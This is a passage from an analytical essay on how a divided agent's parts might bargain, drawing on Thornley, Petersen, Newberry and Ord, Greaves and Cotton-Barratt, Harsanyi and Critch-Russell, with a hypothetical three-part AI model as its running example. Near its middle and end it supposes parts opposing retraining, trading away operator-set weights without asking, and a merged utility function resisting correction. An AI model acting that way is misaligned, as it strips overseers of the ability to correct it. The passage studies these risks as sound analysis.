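A further difficulty is that some amendments can't be reversed. The assistant with three parts has strongly incomplete preferences, because all its parts prefer the compromise to the status quo, while "no exploring" is unranked against both. Under a contract on the pizza model, Curiosity would sometimes allow the move from the status quo to "no exploring", and Task would sometimes allow the move from "no exploring" to the compromise. If "no exploring" removes Curiosity for good, the second move can't happen.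 Curiosity then gets nothing in return for the extra chance of "no exploring", so it has no reason to sign.

### Can an agent keep its gaps and still do well?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that accept being shut down, argued in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post that their proof covers only a short-sighted veto rule. He suggested another, which he called the Caprice Rule, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out any sequence if another available one ends at least as well for every part and better for at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

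Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Under the veto rule, it never makes the first swap. Under the Caprice Rule, it can't end up with mushroom when pepperoni was available, so it makes the first swap and then either stops at anchovy or goes on to pepperoni. So the contract can't improve the outcome, even though the agent still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

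Thornley also argued that a short-sighted agent would feel no pressure to complete its preferences. It would not know that pepperoni had been within reach, so it would have nothing to regret. A far-sighted designer might complete the agent's preferences for it, but in his view the designer would not always gain by doing so. Imagine two equally likely situations. In one, the agent gets a better deal later only if it starts with A, and in the other only if it starts with B. The agent misses the better deal half the time whether it always starts with A, always starts with B or chooses at random. The designer gains from completing the agent's preferences only if one situation is more likely than the other.

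Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. When John and David consider anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the first swap as a gamble with some chance of ending at pepperoni. He compared the agent to someone who can't rank a career as an accountant against one as a musician. If the musician's path came with a small chance of switching to an accountant's job paying a dollar more, that would hardly make the person prefer it. Another participant objected that the gamble never leads to anything the agent ranks lower and sometimes leads to something it ranks higher. Thornley replied that requiring a preference on those grounds would make preferences circular.

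Decision theorists have also not settled how a divided agent should value gambles. The usual method compares gambles by each part's average payoff. Suppose a fair coin toss gives one part 10 and the other 0, so each part averages 5. By this method the agent prefers the toss to a guaranteed 4 for each part, although neither outcome of the toss is better for both parts than the guarantee. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes that a gamble should be preferable only if at least one of its possible outcomes is preferable to some outcome of the alternative. The paper proves that, for an agent with gaps in its preferences across a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with the Independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes the order between them. Anyone who accepts the principle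 has to be careful about contracts that rely on averages.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's side with a set of proofs. It starts from a rule called Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, an agent discards any option it ranks below another available one, then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen's version applies the rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker, under which the agent avoids any acceptable plan that another acceptable plan beat earlier on. He proved that an agent that follows this version, and whose preferences contain no cycles, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds under certainty and, with suitable planning, under uncertainty.

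He then asked whether such an agent would gradually complete its preferences without meaning to. Suppose it turns down pepperoni for anchovy, and someone unexpectedly offers it mushroom. The rule makes it refuse, because it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. From then on it acts as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it doesn't happen if the available outcomes stay the same. He also proves a limit for when new outcomes appear. Sort the options into groups, so that the agent ranks options within a group but not across groups. The agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are groups, so it could still choose either pepperoni or anchovy.

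That proof requires the options to divide into such groups. The full pizza menu doesn't, because John and David both rank sausage above pepperoni and above anchovy, but as a pair they can't rank pepperoni against anchovy. Any committee whose members all fear the same outcome most has the same problem, since it can rank that outcome against every other option.

Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule does all the trammelling at the start, because the agent arbitrarily picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen's article had already considered a similar worry, using a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen added that an agent offered the same unranked options again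 might pick differently, so its first pick doesn't reveal a preference. Petersen seems right about repeated choices, but Wentworth's objection is stronger for an amendment that an agent can make only once, because the agent never gets the chance to pick differently.

Both alternatives to the veto protect the parts less. The Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule exclude only options that some alternative beats for all parts at once. In the assistant's case they exclude the status quo, because the compromise beats it. They don't exclude "no exploring", because Task scores it 9, higher than any other option. An assistant that followed either rule could therefore arbitrarily pick "no exploring" over the compromise and remove Curiosity, whereas vetoes would have blocked that amendment.

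In another online discussion, a critic doubted that refusing to trade is always a loss. He imagined a parent offered a pill that would make him indifferent between his children and the equally good children he might have had. After taking it, he would accept half a cent to have his children replaced. Declining the pill looks reasonable, even though it means turning down a later gain. A defender replied that replacing people who already exist is a special case the committee model was never meant to cover. But a part may be similarly attached to the way things are, in which case the "sure gain" is not a gain by that part's standards.

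### Costly contracts and hidden preferences

Parts that would benefit from a deal may still not reach one. Drafting a contract that covers every pair of options takes effort, and some parts may dislike settling things by lottery. Another reader of the post pointed to a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. In it, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and neither is sure that a sale would benefit both. If either can walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale goes through.

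The seller has an incentive to overstate what the object is worth, and the buyer to understate it, so any procedure that makes honesty worthwhile must sometimes let a good deal fail. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. A sale would benefit both sides half the time, but takes place only about 28% of the time.

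John and David know each other's rankings, so this problem doesn't come up. Curiosity, though, could exaggerate how much losing its veto would hurt it to get a better offer from Task, and the two might fail to agree. How much this matters depends on whether parts can hide anything. In Sotala's robot, each part sees only what reaches the shared workspace, so hiding things would be easy. A program that can read its own code might be able to check what each part wants. The reader who raised the theorem accepted that contracts that automatically reveal private information could get around it, but expected them to require a lot of resources.

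Markets provide some indirect evidence. Wentworth and Lorell point out that most economists deny that a real market acts like a single utility maximiser. If their argument is right, traders are missing gains that everyone could share, and the pair see a business opportunity in arranging contracts to capture them. The missed gains could equally mean that such contracts are hard to write and enforce, even for people with lawyers and courts, which the parts of a mind don't have.

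### What survives of the argument

Wentworth and Lorell have shown that vetoes can be wasteful. If the parts block trades one at a time, expect similar offers, can reverse their moves and can make binding commitments, they all expect to gain by giving up some of their vetoes. This result doesn't establish that every capable agent must end up with a utility function, because the rules of Thornley and Petersen avoid the same waste while leaving preferences incomplete.

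But an agent may have no reason to defend the gaps in its preferences either, as Thornley conceded in the debate. On the usual argument for goal preservation, an agent has a reason to resist having an existing preference reversed. But if it has no preference between two outcomes and acquires one, its later choice between them is no worse by its present standards. Thornley called this a serious limitation of his proposal. He hoped that training could give an agent a separate wish to keep its preferences as they are, though he would not want to rely on it. So even without an incentive to complete its preferences, an agent might let them be completed by accident or by someone else.

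An agent can complete its preferences by strict priority instead of compromise, so that one part always decides and another only breaks ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests priorities of this kind for AI systems, such as always putting an operator's standing instructions before a user's requests. If the assistant put Deference first and let Task break ties, its ranking from best to worst would be the compromise, "no exploring", the status quo and "no asking permission". If it put Task first, "no exploring" would rank highest. Both rankings are complete and put the compromise above the status quo, as all three parts do, but the assistant would keep Curiosity only under the first.

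## Parliaments and bargaining solutions for choosing an amendment

Vetoes protect every part but can leave an agent stuck. Thornley and Petersen's alternative rules would let the assistant pick "no exploring" arbitrarily. Another approach gives each part influence in proportion to its bargaining weight and lets the parts negotiate. Philosophers have worked out the most detailed versions of this idea while studying moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is true.

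A person who is unsure which moral theory is true has a credence in each one, meaning a degree of confidence between 0 and 100%. If each theory is a part and its credence is its bargaining weight, choosing under moral uncertainty looks much like choosing an amendment. But a credence measures how likely the person thinks a theory is to be true, so a good argument can raise or lower it. There is no such standard for how much weight a drive or a habit ought to have.

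### A parliament of moral theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person could imagine their moral theories as parties in a parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post that reprints Bostrom's 2009 summary, calls the method "under-specified". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) filled in many of the details. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

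In the main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| Theory | Kira's credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or lentil curry |

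If Kira follows the theory she finds most credible, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Neither method considers how much is at stake for each theory. Under the human-centred theory, the choice affects only how much she enjoys one meal, but under other theories it could mean the slaughter of a pig or the breach of an absolute rule. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is an informed guess, since the example leaves out how strongly each theory favours one dish over another.

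### Bargaining before a lottery that never happens

The parliament needs a voting rule. Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, so a party with 51% of the seats never has to bargain. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A party with 10% of the seats then has a 10% chance of getting its way, so the larger parties have a reason to offer it a compromise that it prefers to voting for its favourite option.

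The lottery could, however, pick an option that nearly every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the parliament adopts the option with the most votes.

Suppose the assistant with three parts used this parliament to choose an amendment. Without a deal, Task would vote for "no exploring", Deference for the compromise and Curiosity for "no asking permission". Task expects 0.45 × 9 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.85 from the lottery, while Deference expects 4.8 and Curiosity 3.25. Deference and Curiosity would do better under the compromise, but Task would get only 6, so it refuses. No other option or lottery over the options would make all three parts better off, and no two parts can both gain by changing their votes together.

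The vote therefore goes ahead without a deal, and "no exploring" wins with 45 votes out of 100. Curiosity, which expected 3.25, gets 0. The false belief in a lottery contributed to this result. If Deference and Curiosity had known that plurality would decide, they could have put their 55 votes behind the compromise, which both prefer to "no exploring". Task could then have tried to split them with its own offer, which is how voting cycles begin. The trick protects a minority only if some deal is better for everyone than the lottery.

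It also makes the result depend on how many versions of an option come up for a vote. Suppose the assistant could adopt either of two almost identical amendments that end exploration, and Task's delegates split 23 to 22 between them. They see no harm in splitting because they think the two amendments' chances of winning add up. But the compromise then wins with Deference's 30 votes.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would eventually see through the trick, but argue that this doesn't matter for an imaginary parliament, whose delegates can be as ignorant as the theory requires. This defence wouldn't work for an agent with real parts that learn from experience, because after a few votes Curiosity would notice that small parties never win the draw.

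### The Nash bargaining solution

Instead of simulating a debate and a vote, one could calculate what deal the parts ought to reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do this with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. For each option, it takes each part's utility u and subtracts d, the utility that the part would have at the disagreement point. The result is the part's gain from the deal. The formula then raises each gain to the power of that part's weight p and multiplies the results:

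product = (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

The winner is the option with the highest product among those that leave no part worse off than the disagreement point. A lottery over several options also counts as an option, and each part values it at its average utility.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions from which Nash derived the version with equal weights. Changing the units of anyone's utility must not affect the result. No other option may be better than the chosen one for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions must get the same. Removing an option that would have lost must not affect the result. Only maximising the product of the parties' gains satisfies all four. This also tends to favour even divisions. If two parties gain 4 each, the product is 16, but if they gain 2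 and 6, it is 12.

The condition about units means that nobody has to compare a point on Task's scale with a point on Curiosity's. If Curiosity multiplied all its scores by ten, every option's product would rise by the same factor and the order would stay the same. The main rival method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, adds up the scores weighted by credence, so it needs a common scale. Under that method, a theory with tiny credence can determine the choice if it assigns enormous stakes. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, someone would like to give to a malaria charity but has a very slight credence in a religion that says another charity saves souls from eternal damnation.

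Splitting a part into identical copies doesn't change the result either. If Task's 45% belonged to two identical parts with 25% and 20%, both would have the same gain x, and x^0.25 × x^0.20 = x^0.45. This avoids a problem with following the most credible theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 10% confident in egoism and 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. That person would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. The property matters even more for a divided agent, because Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that an agent can be split into parts in any number of ways. However, it covers only exact copies.

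In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories assign three options the scores (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. With equal credences, the compromise of (0.7, 0.7) has a product of 0.7, while a coin toss between the other two has a product of 0.5. The compromise beats every alternative, including every lottery, when credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. Above 70%, the solution is a lottery between the compromise and the option the first theory ranks highest.

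Now suppose the assistant stays as it is unless its parts agree. The compromise gives Task a gain of 2 over the status quo and the other parts a gain of 1 each. "No exploring" leaves Curiosity worse off than the status quo, and "no asking permission" leaves Deference worse off. The Nash solution is therefore the compromise. Mixing in a small chance of another amendment lowers the product of the gains, so no lottery does better.

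### What happens without a deal

The same parts with the same weights chose "no exploring" in the parliament and the compromise under the Nash formula. Most of this difference comes from the disagreement point, the outcome each deal is compared with. It was a lottery in the parliament and the status quo in the Nash calculation.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method work best. Options include doing nothing, a lottery that lets one theory choose, and an imaginary outcome in which every theory gets its worst available score. Applying the formula to the assistant shows how much the result depends on this choice. Scores are listed in the order Task, Deference, Curiosity.

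| Disagreement point | Scores without a deal | Nash solution | Average scores under the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4, 6, 4 | The compromise | 6, 7, 5 |
| Lottery in which one part chooses | 7.85, 4.8, 3.25 | The same lottery | 7.85, 4.8, 3.25 |
| Worst score among all four options | 4, 0, 0 | 46% compromise, 34% "no exploring", 20% "no asking permission" | 7.42, 5.27, 3.70 |
| Worst score among the three amendments | 6, 0, 0 | 60% "no exploring", 36% "no asking permission", 4% compromise | 8.52, 3.88, 2.72 |

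Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a good reason for ignoring options like the status quo when finding the worst scores. They describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is choosing between three reasonable proposals when someone submits a fourth that is bad according to every theory he takes seriously. The bad proposal shouldn't affect how he chooses between the others. But in the assistant's case, ignoring the status quo raises Task's worst score from 4 to 6. Task then gains nothing from the compromise, and the chance of the compromise drops from 46% to 4%.

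Unlike a set of moral theories, an agent with real parts does something when its parts disagree, so its disagreement point depends on how it works. In Wentworth's committee, any member can block a change, so the disagreement point is the status quo. Sotala's robot draws items from its workspace with probability proportional to their votes, which comes close to the lottery. An amendment that replaced vetoes with such a draw would raise Task's score from 6 to 7.85 and lower the other two scores, even though it would not be about exploration or permission.

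A part can also gain leverage by tolerating deadlock better than the others. Suppose a large part with 99% of the weight scores two amendments 10 and 9, and a small part with 1% scores them 0 and 10. If deadlock scores −1,000 for the large part and −1 for the small part, the Nash solution is the small part's favourite. If deadlock instead scores 0 for the large part, the solution is almost always the large part's favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this reversal, and acknowledge that their method can therefore give an unlikely theory control of a decision. A part that could freeze the whole agent with little harm to itself would have the same advantage as the small part in the first case.

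### Proportional shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive the disagreement point from an analogy with a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it as they like. Representatives can also make contracts, but none has to. The disagreement point is what happens if they agree on nothing and each spends their own share.

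In the first case, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between local soup kitchens and a charity that treats children for worms. The representatives have nothing to offer each other, so Jane divides her money in proportion to her credences. Adding up scores weighted by credence would usually send all of it to one charity. If she has 60% credence in the theory that ranks deworming higher, and by each theory's measure its top-ranked charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other, every dollar moved to deworming raises the total.

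Proportional shares can also be wasteful. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If each theory's representative spends half the money, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. A charity that provides malaria nets has some value under both theories. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money spent on fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the paper values the result at 10f − 10c + 3m under the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m under the second. Splitting the money equally between fertility treatment and contraception gives 0 under both theories. Spending it all on nets, which is the Nash solution, gives 3 under both.

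When a choice can't be divided, each representative receives a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in their theory, and the representatives can sign contracts before the draw. In one example, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mine shafts. The person can save all the animals in one shaft, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The lottery, here a coin toss between the shafts, has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Doing nothing has a value of 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to do nothing.

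If the representatives can't agree, the person can either run the lottery or take whichever option is most likely to win it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree among themselves about the lottery. When a theory with 10% credence favours pushing a man in front of a trolley, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

Proportional shares would serve the assistant's parts unequally. Curiosity wants time, which can be divided, so it could spend a quarter of the assistant's hours exploring without anyone's consent. Deference wants the assistant to check with its operators before it acts, and a share of the hours can't satisfy it, because an assistant that acts without permission most of the time has not deferred to anyone. Amendments can't be divided either, so choosing one brings back the lottery that produced 7.85,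 4.8 and 3.25. Taking the most likely option again means "no exploring". Curiosity's property rights would protect its hours in the daily schedule, but not in the choice of amendment, which is the only decision that could abolish those rights.

The method also brings back the problem of duplicates, because the size of a part's gain can depend on how someone chooses to count the parts. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash formula with equal weights, because credences already determine the shares, and they regard the choice of weights as unimportant for their purposes. But suppose two theories can divide 10 points of gain between them in any proportion. The formula gives each theory 5. If one theory is counted as two identical theories, its gain enters the product twice, and it gets about 6.7.

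### One bargain at a time or one for everything

Parts often care about different decisions, which gives them something to trade. Lloyd's 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example with two purchases of 100 units each. One theory cares mostly about the first purchase and the other mostly about the second. If each theory controls half of both purchases, each gets 750 points. If they trade halves, so that each controls all of the purchase it cares more about, each gets 1,100.

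Such a trade is possible only if the parts consider both decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this matters with the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the decision about money matters most, and 50% in a common-sense theory, on which the decision about killing matters most.

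| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, neither theory has anything to trade, so the Nash solution is a coin toss each time, and the two tosses together give each theory 0 on average. If she bargains over both choices at once, the theories agree to let two people die and fund the prevention of extinction, which gives each theory 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious flaw. Planning a whole life at once is impossible, so any way of dividing it into smaller bargains is arbitrary, and the division changes the answer. Adding up weighted scores avoids this problem when the theories all value the choices separately.

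The parliament has the same difficulty. Newberry and Ord note that voting on decisions separately can produce a series that every theory considers worse than another available series. A single vote on all the decisions would prevent this, but nobody could work out its result. They recommend using common sense about which decisions to put to the parliament.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more principled answer, which they call decisionism. A person's options are the plans they can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should bargain over both. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so nobody needs to bargain over one. This limit is reasonable for humans, but an AI system that could adopt a rule for all its later choices in one step would have far more options by this standard, and its parts would have to settle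 far more at once.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) argues that a theory with 60% of a person's credence does better to strike a deal with a theory that has 40% than to overpower it whenever they disagree, because the weaker theory could later refuse to cooperate when the stronger one needs its help. This reasoning fails if the decision is whether to remove the weaker part. Once Curiosity is removed, it can't withhold cooperation from Task, so it has to secure its terms in the same bargain that decides its removal.

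### Guaranteed shares and coin tosses

The Nash formula tends to spread gains among the parts. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and a logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra point counts for more when it goes to a part that has gained little. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first present this as an attraction, because many people who are torn between two causes want to support both.

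Greaves and Cotton-Barratt then argue that the formula captures the wish to split donations in the wrong way. James is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals, and each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its charity receives. Under the formula, splitting the money equally may be the best choice, but tossing a coin and giving everything to the winning charity is just as good, because each theory gets the same average score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin.

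An amendment could guarantee exploration a quarter of the assistant's time, or it could give exploration a 25% chance of getting all the time and a 75% chance of being removed. These arrangements are very different, because Curiosity would probably disappear under the second. But exploration gets the same number of hours on average under both, so if Curiosity's scores simply count hours, the formula treats them as equal.

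Curiosity could report scores that reflect its dislike of the gamble, but this may weaken its position. Lloyd considers a person with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the health theory is risk-averse and the disagreement point is a lottery, it accepts a worse deal to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and the Nash solution gives it only about half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. His own method replaces the Nash formula with a rule that compares how each side ranks the possible deals.

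Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament can choose compromises that a weighted sum of scores would never select. Suppose two theories score two extreme options as (10, 1) and (1, 10), and a middle option as (5, 5). Whatever the credences, one of the extremes has a higher weighted sum than the middle option. But a fair coin toss between the extremes gives both theories an average of 5.5, so delegates who judge lotteries by their averages would also reject the middle option. With unequal numbers of delegates, at least one side would still reject it. The claim therefore holds only for delegates who dislike gambles for reasons their scores leave out.

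In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding up weighted scores, in which the theories' scores are first rescaled to be equally spread out. Their main reasons were the gap between small and large bargains and the treatment of coin tosses. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it is less easily swayed by unlikely theories with enormous stakes. They softened their conclusion in the published version of 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, saying that bargaining was not obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior".

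### Whether parts may trade their seats

Newberry and Ord let delegates trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, which leaves each theory's number of seats unchanged. If delegates could trade seats, a theory could gain permanent influence, and its power would no longer match the person's confidence in it.

This possibility came up in the online discussion of *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* One comment described delegates who care most about open-ended futures and would give up near-term power in exchange for more power later if the future turned out a certain way. The discussion also included the point that a parliament able to make deals could agree on a single goal to follow from then on. That would formally end the moral uncertainty, though the goal would have to respond to facts unknown at the time. If the parts of a divided agent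 made the same agreement, they would be consenting to lock in that goal.

Trading seats over time causes problems when credences change. Suppose a person has 30% credence in a theory, and its delegates give up ten seats now in exchange for twenty next year. Before the year is over, the person reads a criticism that lowers their credence to 5%. If the parliament honours the deal, a theory that the person has almost abandoned will control a large block of seats. If it cancels the deal, the delegates who received the ten seats will have used them for a year and given nothing in return.

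Lloyd argues that the old contract should not stand, because no one should be governed by the "dead hand" of their past credences or evidence. Instead, at every decision, the person should work out which contracts the theories would have made if the person had always had today's credences and evidence, and then act on those.

One of his examples shows a drawback of this. There is a 20% chance that 100 extra units of money will arrive later. Two theories would each control half of it, and one would suffer badly if the other spent its half freely. That theory therefore gives up its preferred use of its own money today in exchange for control over part of the other's half. Under the original contract, about 75 of the extra units would go to the purchase it favours. If the money arrives, Lloyd recalculates as if everyone had known that it would, and the figure falls to about 55. But the contract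 was a kind of insurance, and insurance is worth buying only if it pays out in full when the unlikely event occurs. His argument seems stronger for changes in credence than for changes in luck, because when credence in a theory falls, the person has a reason to think the theory is wrong.

A divided agent may have no credences to protect. If its parts' weights only reflect how much power each part has, trading away seats is a concession like any other, and forbidding it would rule out deals that could benefit every part. The case is different if someone chose the weights for a reason. Suppose the assistant's operators gave Deference 30% so that the assistant would take their wishes into account. If Deference traded its seats to Task, even on terms both liked, the assistant would undo the operators' decision without asking them.

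Selling seats is also risky for the seller. Task might offer to support the compromise if Curiosity hands over its 25 seats. The compromise scores 5 for Curiosity, against 3.25 from the lottery, but that 5 assumes exploration continues. With 70% of the seats, Task could propose "no exploring" again the next day, and Curiosity would have no vote.

Even if trading were banned, parts would still care about gaining or losing seats. Plant imagines a philanthropist with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, who expects further study of moral philosophy to bring both to 50%. The delegates who would lose seats have a reason to oppose the study, although it would help the philanthropist choose well. Someone with fully consistent beliefs could not be in this position, because anyone who expected to move to 50% would already have done so. But the weights of drives and habits can change predictably.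 An AI system might predict that its next round of training will strengthen Task and weaken Curiosity, which would give Curiosity a reason to oppose the training.

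## Merging parts into one utility function, and why the weights move

Jenny's two moral theories both did better when they bargained over her two choices together. The same reasoning favours an even larger bargain, in which the parts of an agent agree once on a single utility function, built from their own, and leave every later decision to it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi worked out what such a function must look like if the parts want to rule out any choice that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off.

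### Harsanyi's theorem

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. It is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would be a Pareto improvement on it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain Harsanyi's result in these terms. If the parts agree about what each policy would lead to, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities:

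total = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

No weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and they never change.

In the proof, which is mostly geometric, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the average utilities it gives the parts. An agent that can choose between two policies by lottery can reach every point on the line between them, so the attainable points form a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes. An efficient policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, where a line can always touch the shape without cutting into it. (With three parts, the line becomes a plane.) The tilt of the line gives the weights, because every point on it has the same weighted sum of utilities and no attainable point lies beyond it.

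In Newberry and Ord's example, two theories scored the extreme options (10, 1) and (1, 10) and the middle option (5, 5). The middle option lies below the line between the extremes, so no weighted sum picks it. If each theory scored it 6, it would lie above that line, and a weighted sum would pick it as long as neither theory had more than five ninths of the weight.

Here are the weighted sums for the assistant, using the parts' bargaining weights:

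| Option | Task (45%) + Deference (30%) + Curiosity (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 2.70 + 2.10 + 1.25 | 6.05 |
| No exploring | 4.05 + 1.80 + 0 | 5.85 |
| No asking permission | 3.60 + 0 + 1.75 | 5.35 |
| Status quo | 1.80 + 1.80 + 1.00 | 4.60 |

The compromise wins only narrowly. If three percentage points of weight moved from Curiosity to Task, "no exploring" would win by 6.12 to 6.08. The result also depends on the units, unlike the Nash solution. If Task multiplied all its scores by 1.2, "no exploring" would win by 6.66 to 6.59, even though Task's preferences hadn't changed. So a weight in a merged function both gives a part influence and converts that part's scale into the common one.

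The parts still have to bargain over the weights, because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine them. They could, for instance, find the Nash solution and then work out which weights would select it. But they need to do this only once. After the merger, the assistant has a single utility function that covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, which John and David's pizza contract did not. Omohundro's argument then applies to the assistant as a whole, so the assistant has a reason to protect its weights of 45%, 30% and 25% from later changes. This makes it harder to correct than an assistant whose parts are still bargaining.

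### Betting on the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch and Russell asked what an efficient policy looks like when they don't. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

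If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds, it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives Alice the whole cake. At the two boundaries the robot is indifferent and could let the colour break the tie, but even then either Alice or Bob averages at most 20.

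Critch and Russell proved that an efficient policy for two parties with different beliefs picks, at every step, the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[u₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed, given what the agent did. E₁[u₁] is party 1's expected utility from the action under its own beliefs, updated on those observations. This expectation depends on what the agent will do later, so the formula is recursive and the calculation works backwards from the last step.

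In the cake example with equal weights, suppose the robot sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. The weights have moved without anyone reopening the bargain or threatening to leave it.

The proof uses an imaginary coin, which *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes in more detail. A weighted coin puts a single agent either in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her utility counts, or in one that works as Bob believes, where only his does. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. Its average payoff is w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂], the same sum that an efficient policy maximises, so the best policy for this agent is also efficient for Alice and Bob. The agent treats each observation as evidence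 about which world it is in, and a red cake raises its probability for Alice's world from 50% to 90%. In the real situation there is no coin, and that 90% is Alice's share of the robot's priorities.

If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. Small disagreements may not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the robot would do better to split the cake.

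The bet looks good to both only because they disagree about the cake's colour. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, which is less in total than the 40 they would have had from splitting the cake. Alice expects Bob to get 3 on average, and Bob expects the same for Alice. Each therefore thinks the other is making a mistake, whereas John and David could each see that the other also gained when they gave up their vetoes.

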